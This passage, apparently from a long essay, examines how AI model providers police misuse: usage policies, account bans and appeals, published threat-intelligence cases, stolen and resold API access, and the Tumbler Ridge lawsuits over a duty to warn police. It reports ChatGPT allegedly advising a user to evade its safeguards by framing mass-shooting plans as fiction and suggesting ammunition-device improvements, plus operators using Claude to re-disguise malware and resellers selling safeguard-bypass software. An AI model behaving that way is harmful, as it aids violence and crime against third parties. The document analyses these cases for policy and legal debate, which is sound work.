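Critics of these decisions object that a few executives can remove a lawful organisation from the internet without answering to anyone. Prince has made the same objection to his own decision on the Daily Stormer, which he called "arbitrary". He wrote that courts and legislators have the political legitimacy to restrict content that companies lack. Berger raises a similar concern about Microsoft, which showed that a private company can switch off part of a state's surveillance programme. He asks whether Microsoft's objection would extend to Word and Excel.

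The companies reply that no supplier has to serve everyone. Smith told his staff that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and decides for itself what to offer. Rothstein noted that the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies such as AWS. This is a good answer to the claim that Amazon had to keep hosting Parler. Forcing a company to help with surveillance it considers wrong would also be a perverse way to protect people from private power.

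But a right to refuse customers doesn't excuse using it carelessly, and the argument for that right is less convincing when the customer has nowhere else to go. Only a handful of companies may be able to protect a site that attracts large DDoS attacks. One of those companies should need better reasons to refuse a customer than a web host with hundreds of competitors does.

Fair procedure would address much of the objection while preserving the right to refuse service. Prince described due process as knowing the rules in advance and having decisions made publicly and not arbitrarily. A customer also needs to know the accusation, have a chance to answer it, and be able to appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. In an emergency, the company can suspend service first and hear the customer within days. Prince wanted a way for companies to work quickly with legal authorities in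 such cases, and said that none existed. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider overseeing decisions like Microsoft's, though he warns that they might restrict companies too hastily.

### Which lessons fit model providers

The argument from depth doesn't much help a provider that hosts its own model, because the provider processes every request and can refuse a single one without closing the customer's account. The argument suits a company that supplies the provider's electricity or protects its website from attack.

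However, a provider can process a request without anyone reading it. If a journalist asks what a customer did last year, a provider that has agreed to keep no prompts could be in Microsoft's position. It would still have billing records, traffic volumes and its employees' correspondence, and Microsoft's investigation suggests that a provider can learn a good deal from these.

Cloudflare's treatment of large customers is also worth copying. If one shop on a platform of millions breaks Cloudflare's hosting rules, Cloudflare doesn't automatically cut off the whole platform. A model provider could likewise ask a business to remove an offending end user before suspending everyone who uses its product, unless the business itself broke the rules.

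The thirty complaints about the debt-collection start-up would justify pausing its access while the provider investigates. The provider should tell the founders which debts people dispute, ask for the records behind them, and have someone outside the sales team decide within a few days. An honest firm with a faulty database could resume work after a short delay.

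## Self-policing by model providers and the record of misuse

Microsoft learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing on its servers. A company that hosts its own AI model can often find out sooner what its customers are doing, because every request passes through its computers and it may keep a copy for weeks. Supporters of self-policing point to this access, and add that the provider can close an account within hours and that its engineers know which tricks get past the model's safeguards. A regulator would have to get this information from the provider, and a court might not hear it for years.

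These are good reasons to give the provider a large part in preventing misuse, but they don't show that it will look hard enough or treat its customers fairly. The same company writes the rules, investigates breaches and hears appeals, and it earns money from the customers it investigates. Some providers now publish accounts of the misuse they have caught, so readers can check part of the case for self-policing against what happened.

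### From contract to ban

A provider's policing begins with its contract, which requires business customers to accept the usage policy and hold their own end users to it. The debt-collection start-up would therefore be responsible to the provider for whatever its staff type. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other connected software. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has required companies to get approval before selling direct access to OpenAI's models, though not before building products on them.

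OpenAI used to check much more in advance. Developers needed its approval for their applications until October 2022, and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then relied on monitoring to catch violations. Reviewing every application would be very slow now that so many businesses use these models, but the change took OpenAI from an approach resembling an exporter's to one resembling a cloud company's.

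Most customers face only light checks when they open an account. OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age, and may deactivate those who don't. Anthropic runs verification programmes for people in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want its safeguards adjusted to their work. Neither check would stop the founders of the debt-collection start-up, who can prove who they are. Organised criminals can also get past such checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that used software to open accounts in bulk at online exchanges and marketplaces and complete the sites' identity checks.

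Once a customer is active, providers use software to look for suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company also uses software to summarise many conversations, so investigators can spot patterns that no single message would reveal.

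Software most easily detects material that someone has already identified. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching and only 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 126,597 for the same months, but the two companies' users and products differ so much that the gap reveals little about how hard each one looks. Hash-matching can't be used to check the start-up's letters, because there is no list of known fraudulent letters to compare them with.

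People review some of what the software flags. If they confirm a violation, Anthropic may warn the customer, slow or suspend its access, or close the account. Google notifies the user. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the person's whole Google account. All three companies accept appeals, but each one decides them itself.

Providers try to learn from serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who identify, where they can, who was behind the activity, and use their findings to improve detection. Anthropic and OpenAI also pass information to other companies and the authorities. Whether a provider must warn the police about a dangerous user is a separate legal question.

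These stages would probably not expose the debt-collection fraud until somebody complained. OpenAI accepts reports from outsiders, so a debtor's complaint could alert a reviewer to the account even if no software had flagged it.

### Where the usage policies disagree

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban fraud, malware and child sexual abuse material. Their policies differ more on uses that are often legal but which some people consider dangerous or offensive. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

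| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception, such as fake supporters, hidden sponsors and false voting information | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
| Policing and surveillance | Requires approval for police, intelligence and national-security work; bans real-time biometric identification in public | Bans tracking people without consent, facial recognition and decisions about whom to arrest or charge | Bans tracking people without consent |
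| Sexual content involving adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Bans all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans sexually explicit content such as pornography |

A council candidate who wants help with an honest leaflet could use Claude or Gemini, but using OpenAI's models for this appears to break its rules. A novelist writing a love scene would have more freedom with OpenAI. These differences are a point in favour of self-policing, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another, and no single executive decides what everyone may write. They also let people who want to misuse a model look for the most lenient provider, although this wouldn't help with fraud, since all three companies forbid it.

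The exceptions are harder to defend. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some restrictions, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Google may make an exception whenever it thinks the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Some flexibility is sensible, because tracking that would be wrong for a stalker can be justified for police looking for a kidnapped child. But governments are also the customers with the most power to abuse surveillance, and the public can't easily find out what a provider has agreed to let them do.

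*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned disinformation and the same number banned harassment, but only nine mentioned political content and seven mentioned weapons or surveillance. Anthropic had 69 restrictions, OpenAI 46, and the smaller company Writer 14. These counts don't measure strictness, because a short list that bans everything illegal can still cover a great deal.

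Klyman's criticisms of enforcement were more serious. Developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules, and he warned that very strict enforcement could shut out researchers and block useful work. He noted that the European Union's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them. His data are from April 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about the misuse they catch, but the developers still decide what is acceptable.

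Providers also try to settle in their contracts who is responsible for a model's output. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as of 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms and then resolved their disagreements. All six made users solely responsible for whether the model's output met the provider's rules, although users had no control over how the model worked. A user could therefore lose an account because of something the model wrote. None of the services gave any assurance about quality.

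Pandit and colleagues think such terms are probably unfair under European consumer law. They also cite earlier research by Edwards and colleagues, who found that 13 providers were assigning legal risks to users and presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries. That claim of neutrality is awkward for a company that writes dozens of rules and watches for breaches, though the provider can fairly reply that being able to close an account doesn't give it control over every sentence. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a debtor who never signed the start-up's terms can still sue the provider. The terms may then help the provider recover money from the founders, as xAI is trying to do with one of its users.

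### Cases the providers have published

Anthropic reported two cases in 2025 that now look like early examples of a trend. In August it described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed this campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

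On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a much longer set of cases of misuse that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic found that state-backed groups, criminal gangs and individuals were all now using AI agents to run large parts of their attacks.

One of the most serious cases was a Russian espionage campaign. The operators' methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The operators used Claude at every stage, including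 to disguise their malware again whenever security software recognised it. Anthropic disrupted the activity but did not say in its account how it first noticed the group or how long the group had been using Claude. Microsoft had already published its own findings in July on the part of the campaign that reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate their messages, and forge documents. Some posed as police officers collecting fines. Their conversations suggest that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and did not say when the operation began. It banned the accounts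 and shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities. It also found records of workers' debts and references to escape attempts, so some of the people it banned may have been victims of trafficking.

An outside tip also exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary company, alerted Anthropic to a man in Bangui who was using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The station broadcast it every day, and other news outlets repeated it. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The man then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour.

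A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude on a larger scale with less effect. Anthropic traced to it about 70 fake news sites that had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The sites' politics changed to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic removed the account and says it acted before the sites could build a real audience. Hardly anyone seems to have read them, but the agency had registered their domains in mid-2025, so it had probably been at work for months.

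In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two more influence campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives set up a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was therefore genuine, and an OpenAI reviewer who saw only that work would have had little reason to object.

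Outsiders mattered in several of these cases, as they did for cloud companies, even though the model providers could see the requests. A provider can see someone preparing a scam or a propaganda campaign, while WhatsApp sees the messages arrive and a journalist in Bangui can hear the broadcast. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation once the material leaves its platform, and it relies on other companies and public reporting for the rest.

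### Stolen keys and resold access

Providers find misuse especially hard to detect when it comes from an honest customer's account. A business using hosted access identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the business's name. According to Anthropic, thieves gain something to sell, computing that somebody else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears to be the customer's own.

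In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist had written software to find keys that businesses had accidentally left in public, and switched between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. He or she pursued 42 targets, got into at least 14, and took data that included about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The activist also built a site where anyone could look up members of a political movement by name. Anthropic eventually disrupted the campaign.

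Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Members of the wider group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One of their break-ins went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted victims and the authorities.

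These cases weaken the claim that providers can act within hours. A provider can close an account that quickly once it knows about the misuse, but finding the misuse may take weeks, and by then the data has been stolen. A ban can't undo the theft, so a provider that relies on bans has to detect misuse very early.

Checking a customer's identity doesn't prevent misuse of stolen keys either, because the customer is who it claims to be. In every case Anthropic described, the thieves had taken the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. That makes customers partly responsible, and a business can protect its keys fairly cheaply. But the provider is better placed to notice unusual activity, such as a furniture shop's account starting to probe foreign computer networks. It could then pause the key and call the shop.

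Microsoft has also sued over stolen access. In July 2024 it discovered that people were using stolen customer keys to the Azure OpenAI service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was reselling this access along with software for getting around the safeguards, and buyers used it to make abusive images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft cut off the stolen access, sued in a federal court in Virginia that December, and got permission to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can reach the people running a resale business, who can switch to another stolen key if Microsoft only closes one account. But lawsuits are slow, and defendants abroad may never appear.

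People who buy from illegal resellers can be victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model. It also stole their login details and sold them to other resellers. Zhang and colleagues' tests of shadow APIs also pointed to model substitution.

### What the published record leaves out

Threat reports include only the misuse that a provider detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones. Companies also have reasons to publish cases that make them look vigilant and their models look powerful. Readers can't tell from these reports how many operations went unnoticed, or whether any were larger than the published ones.

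Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and someone who asks for malware is probably easier to catch than someone who asks for an innocent-looking piece of a larger plan, so the true proportion among all attackers could be quite different.

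Anthropic also says that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce the harm it can do in cyberattacks. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but it is also possible that fewer misusers had access to these models, or that those who did were better at hiding.

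It is difficult to tell how much a model added to a crime, because nobody can rerun the crime without it. Anthropic tries to judge whether AI made an attack faster, larger or deeper, and the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom were university students in Hunan, used Claude to search network equipment for security flaws and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Two students would have struggled to do that by themselves. The French agency's 8,913 articles were also far more than a small staff could have written, but the extra articles did little harm because so few people read them.

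The cases also don't show how many innocent people a provider has cut off. Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals are more useful for this. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026. These totals include people who broke other terms or used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so most of the accounts may have had nothing to do with fraud or hacking.

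In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 10.6 per cent. In the previous six months, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3.3 per cent. The rate rose either because Anthropic was making more mistakes or because it had become more willing to correct them.

The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than 42,000, because some wrongly banned people give up and some good appeals fail. If all 11.4 million bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones were, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is almost certainly too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people running large numbers of fake accounts. With a range this wide, nobody outside the company can say how accurate its policing is.

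Some mistakes have nothing to do with judgement. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone replying to rvarella acknowledged that "a known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but didn't say how many. A wrongful deactivation is a nuisance for a person who uses ChatGPT for recipes, but a business whose product depends on the model could lose customers before anyone reads its appeal.

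### Whether misusers simply go elsewhere

Critics object that strict policing only moves misuse to other suppliers. A fraudster whom OpenAI bans can buy resold access or download an open-weight model, while honest customers still face identity checks and mistaken bans.

Recent findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre give this objection some support. On 24 November, the agency described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers had become faster and more persistent at lower cost, largely because hacking software, originally made for security testing, was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

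The agency's findings show that attackers have alternatives, but not that bans drove attackers to them. Someone who never had an account with a provider might choose an open model because it is cheap. Proving that bans caused the switch would require tracking banned users to their next supplier, which a provider can rarely do.

There is better evidence that misusers can switch. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding people who used several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after OpenAI disrupted it and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers attacking Ukraine had used malware that queried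 Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

But some criminals try hard to get access to a particular hosted model. The Russian-speaking group that opened accounts in bulk also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. The group is unlikely to have gone to such trouble if a model it could download for free had been just as good. The general trade in stolen keys is weaker evidence, because a thief may only want free computing or a way to hide their identity behind someone else's.

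As with Kraakman's gatekeepers, the objection that misusers will go elsewhere is weaker when only a few hosted models can do what they want, at least until someone releases an equally capable open model. Misusers who move to a reseller may also get a weaker model and have their passwords stolen.

Driving misusers away has a drawback even when it works, because the provider can no longer watch them. OpenAI had information to pass on to WhatsApp and the authorities because it could see the Cambodian scammers' conversations. If the scammers had been running an open model on their own computers, no provider could have seen them. The chance to gather such information is a reason to investigate a network before banning it, but a weak reason to leave it running while people are losing their savings.

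### The incentive not to look

A provider pays for reviewers and loses fees when it closes accounts, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Suppose the debt-collection start-up pays the provider $3,000 a year and its fraud costs debtors $200,000. A $500 review that was certain to expose the fraud would be well worth the money for society. But paying for the review and closing the account would leave the provider $3,500 worse off after a year, so a provider that considered only its own finances wouldn't do the review.

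In practice, providers have other reasons to look for misuse. A scandal could cost them far more than $3,500, large business customers don't want to share a supplier with criminals, and companies that police themselves well may persuade legislators to leave them alone. These reasons are strongest when the misuse is by spies and hackers who make headlines, and weak when a thousand debtors each lose $400 and don't know which model wrote the letter.

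A provider's commercial interests can also influence which misuse it pursues. OpenAI's current policy covers fraud, scams, spam and impersonation in a single line, but has a section on using its models' output to train competing ones. Klyman found in 2024 that developers used their policies to keep competitors out. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model trained this way may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is legitimate, but acting on it also protects OpenAI's business, so the company needs no outside pressure to do so.

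Providers face a more awkward conflict of interest when they police political speech about AI. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. One group produced comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. If the accounts were part of a covert foreign campaign, OpenAI was right to ban them, and it would presumably have banned similar accounts that praised data centres. But OpenAI was judging criticism of its own industry, and it did not need independent approval for the bans.

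Investigating also creates evidence that can be used in court, the perverse effect of liability that worries Ramakrishnan. Even a published threat report could help a plaintiff by showing that the company could foresee the next similar case.

A court may treat an order to ignore complaints as wilful blindness, but a provider can more easily hire too few reviewers to read them. Understaffing may be negligent, but it shows up in a budget rather than in any customer's file, and the provider can truthfully say that nobody knew about a customer's fraud. An outside auditor could check for this by asking how many people review alerts and how long alerts wait to be read. The totals of bans and appeals that Anthropic publishes include neither number.

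## Whether a provider must warn the police about a dangerous user

A provider with enough reviewers will sometimes find a user who seems likely to hurt somebody. It can close the account, but that does little to protect the people in danger. OpenAI closed one such account in June 2025 without telling the police. Eight months later, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A court now has to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report her.

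### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers. They considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". She then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after her name became public.

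Less is certain about the discussions inside the company. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the police. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended referring the user to the police and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. No court has tested this allegation, which relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

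On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. That spring Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). His apology did not amount to admitting that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

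Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. The aiding and abetting claim faces the same difficulty over intent as Florida's criminal investigation. In early September lawyers announced 30 more suits by witnesses, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for them because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

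OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the suits, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to try them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI says the case involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In a separate motion, OpenAI argues that no law required it to report the shooter. It filed that motion several weeks before a largely unredacted version became public on 7 December. As of 8 December, there were no reports of a ruling on either motion.

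The public can now read much of what Van Rootselaar allegedly wrote, because Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December to keep the conversations sealed. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaints. In spring 2025 she told ChatGPT that she thought about "a mass casualty attack". It allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realized. She said she enjoyed hers and sometimes thought about acting on them. In another conversation she said she was going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and ChatGPT allegedly told her, "I'm not calling the cops."

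OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says she disliked the more cautious replies she got after updates in autumn 2025, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. These claims could all be true even if some of ChatGPT's other replies were terrible. The refusals may also help the plaintiffs, because a company whose model has refused a user hundreds of times has had plenty of warning about her. The strength of that argument depends on how many of the refusals came before the ban in June.

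### How OpenAI's threshold changed

Someone who enjoys imagining a massacre but mentions no date could easily fall below a threshold of "credible and imminent planning". Such a strict threshold spares many harmless people a visit from the police, but it works better for a threat to kill someone tonight than for an attack that takes months to prepare.

O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

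Her letter of 26 February 2026 places these changes "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would not say exactly when. The date matters in court because US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using precautions a company took after an injury to prove that it had been careless before. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, that protection wouldn't apply, and the families could ask why nobody went back to the accounts it had recently banned for violence. The minister later said OpenAI had agreed to re-examine old cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not confirm this.

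OpenAI's April policy, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before the company notifies the police. It also describes less drastic steps. OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact.

### The rule against a duty to warn, and *Tarasoff*

In most of the United States and Canada, a person who sees a stranger about to step in front of a bus has no legal duty to shout. Someone who learns of another person's violent plans generally has no duty to warn the victim either. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or with the dangerous person, such as a school's relationship with its pupils or a prison's with its inmates.

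*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended that exception to psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

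Many states followed California, but Texas's highest court refused to do so in 1999. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI denies having even this duty, and Law360 reports that in a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting, the company denies any duty to warn.

### Whether *Tarasoff* fits a model provider

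To win on this theory, the families must persuade the court that OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar was enough like a therapist's with a patient. A therapist chooses to treat particular people, has training in judging danger and can sometimes have a patient committed to hospital. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of users, and its staff know almost none of them. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that a website owed no duty to a user who died after finding a heroin dealer through it, because the site's neutral features had not created the danger.

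A company is more like a therapist once a reviewer reads a particular user's conversations. It may then know things about the user that nobody else does, and it has to decide what to do about them. But the reviewer is checking for broken rules, not treating a patient, and can do little to control the user beyond closing the account. A court could reasonably find a special relationship between the company and the user, though it would be creating a new kind of special relationship.

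The families also have an argument that doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*. The rule that there is no duty to warn doesn't protect people who helped create the danger. According to the Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made. If that is right, OpenAI was more than a bystander and may have owed a duty of care because of what its product did.

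Violence is difficult to predict, even for professionals. The American Psychiatric Association told the *Tarasoff* court that therapists can't reliably foresee it. The court replied that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that Poddar's therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. People who review chat logs have no settled professional standard to follow, and OpenAI says it did not identify an imminent plan. But if the whistleblowers are right that OpenAI's own staff recommended calling the police, those staff had judged the danger serious, and a jury could ask whether the managers had a good reason to disagree.

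The families will find it hard to show that there was an identifiable victim. The potential targets in the complaints include the Edmonton mall and a high-rise in Calgary, both in the neighbouring province of Alberta. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and did so within a day of his release. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a particular child and a warning to every parent would have achieved little. This reasoning is less persuasive for a duty to call the police, who can visit the dangerous person without knowing whom she might attack.

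Canadian law is slightly more flexible on this point. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal an accused man's plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. A clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group was enough to permit disclosure, but the decision doesn't require it.

The plaintiffs must also show that a report would have made a difference. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy". To win in negligence, the province has to show that a call probably would have. Canadian police can seek a warrant to take guns from someone who is dangerous, so a referral in June might have left Van Rootselaar unarmed. But the police might instead have spoken to her and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. Most of the evidence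 about what the RCMP would have done is in British Columbia, which gives some support to OpenAI's request to move the trial.

### Reporting child abuse material without having to search

A US statute already requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. But the statute does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material. If it did, defendants could argue that providers were searching on the government's behalf without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence.

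A similar rule for threats to life would let a provider choose whether to look for them but require it to report any it found. OpenAI had already looked in June 2025. The rule would be harder to apply to threats than to abuse images, because a reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image, which is itself illegal, whereas a violent message could be part of a novel, a bad joke, an unwanted thought or a plan. Providers could also avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers.

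Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life. The act also forbids governments from requiring them to carry out general monitoring. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### The dangers of reporting too much

Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). If one in a million of a provider's 500 million users were planning a killing, and the provider wrongly reported only one in 10,000 harmless users, the police would get about 50,000 false reports and at most 500 true ones. Some of the false reports would send armed officers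 to the home of a thriller writer or somebody in a mental-health crisis. This is a conclusive objection to forwarding whatever the software flags, but a much weaker one to reporting the few cases in which trained reviewers have concluded that a threat is serious.

Privacy is a further objection. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that making companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police would raise concerns under Canada's Charter of Rights. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would instead require companies to disclose how they handle such cases. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise a reporting threshold that is too high, but it would not by itself have alerted the RCMP to Van Rootselaar. A duty to report only what reviewers have already found would expose fewer conversations than compulsory monitoring, though users would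 still know that the company might pass what they wrote to the police.

If providers had to warn the police, some users might stop confiding in anyone. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may need to talk about them to get help. There is some evidence for this worry from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states in 2014 and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of therapy, and it doesn't show how chatbot users would behave, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

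The effect of a duty to report also depends on who receives the reports. Some governments call peaceful opponents terrorists, so a provider that promised to tell the local police about every "extremist" would be turning in dissidents. A law could limit the duty to threats of death or serious injury, but a repressive government could write a broader one. Providers operating under such a government would have to choose between obeying the law, keeping less data and leaving the country.

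### Proposals since the shooting

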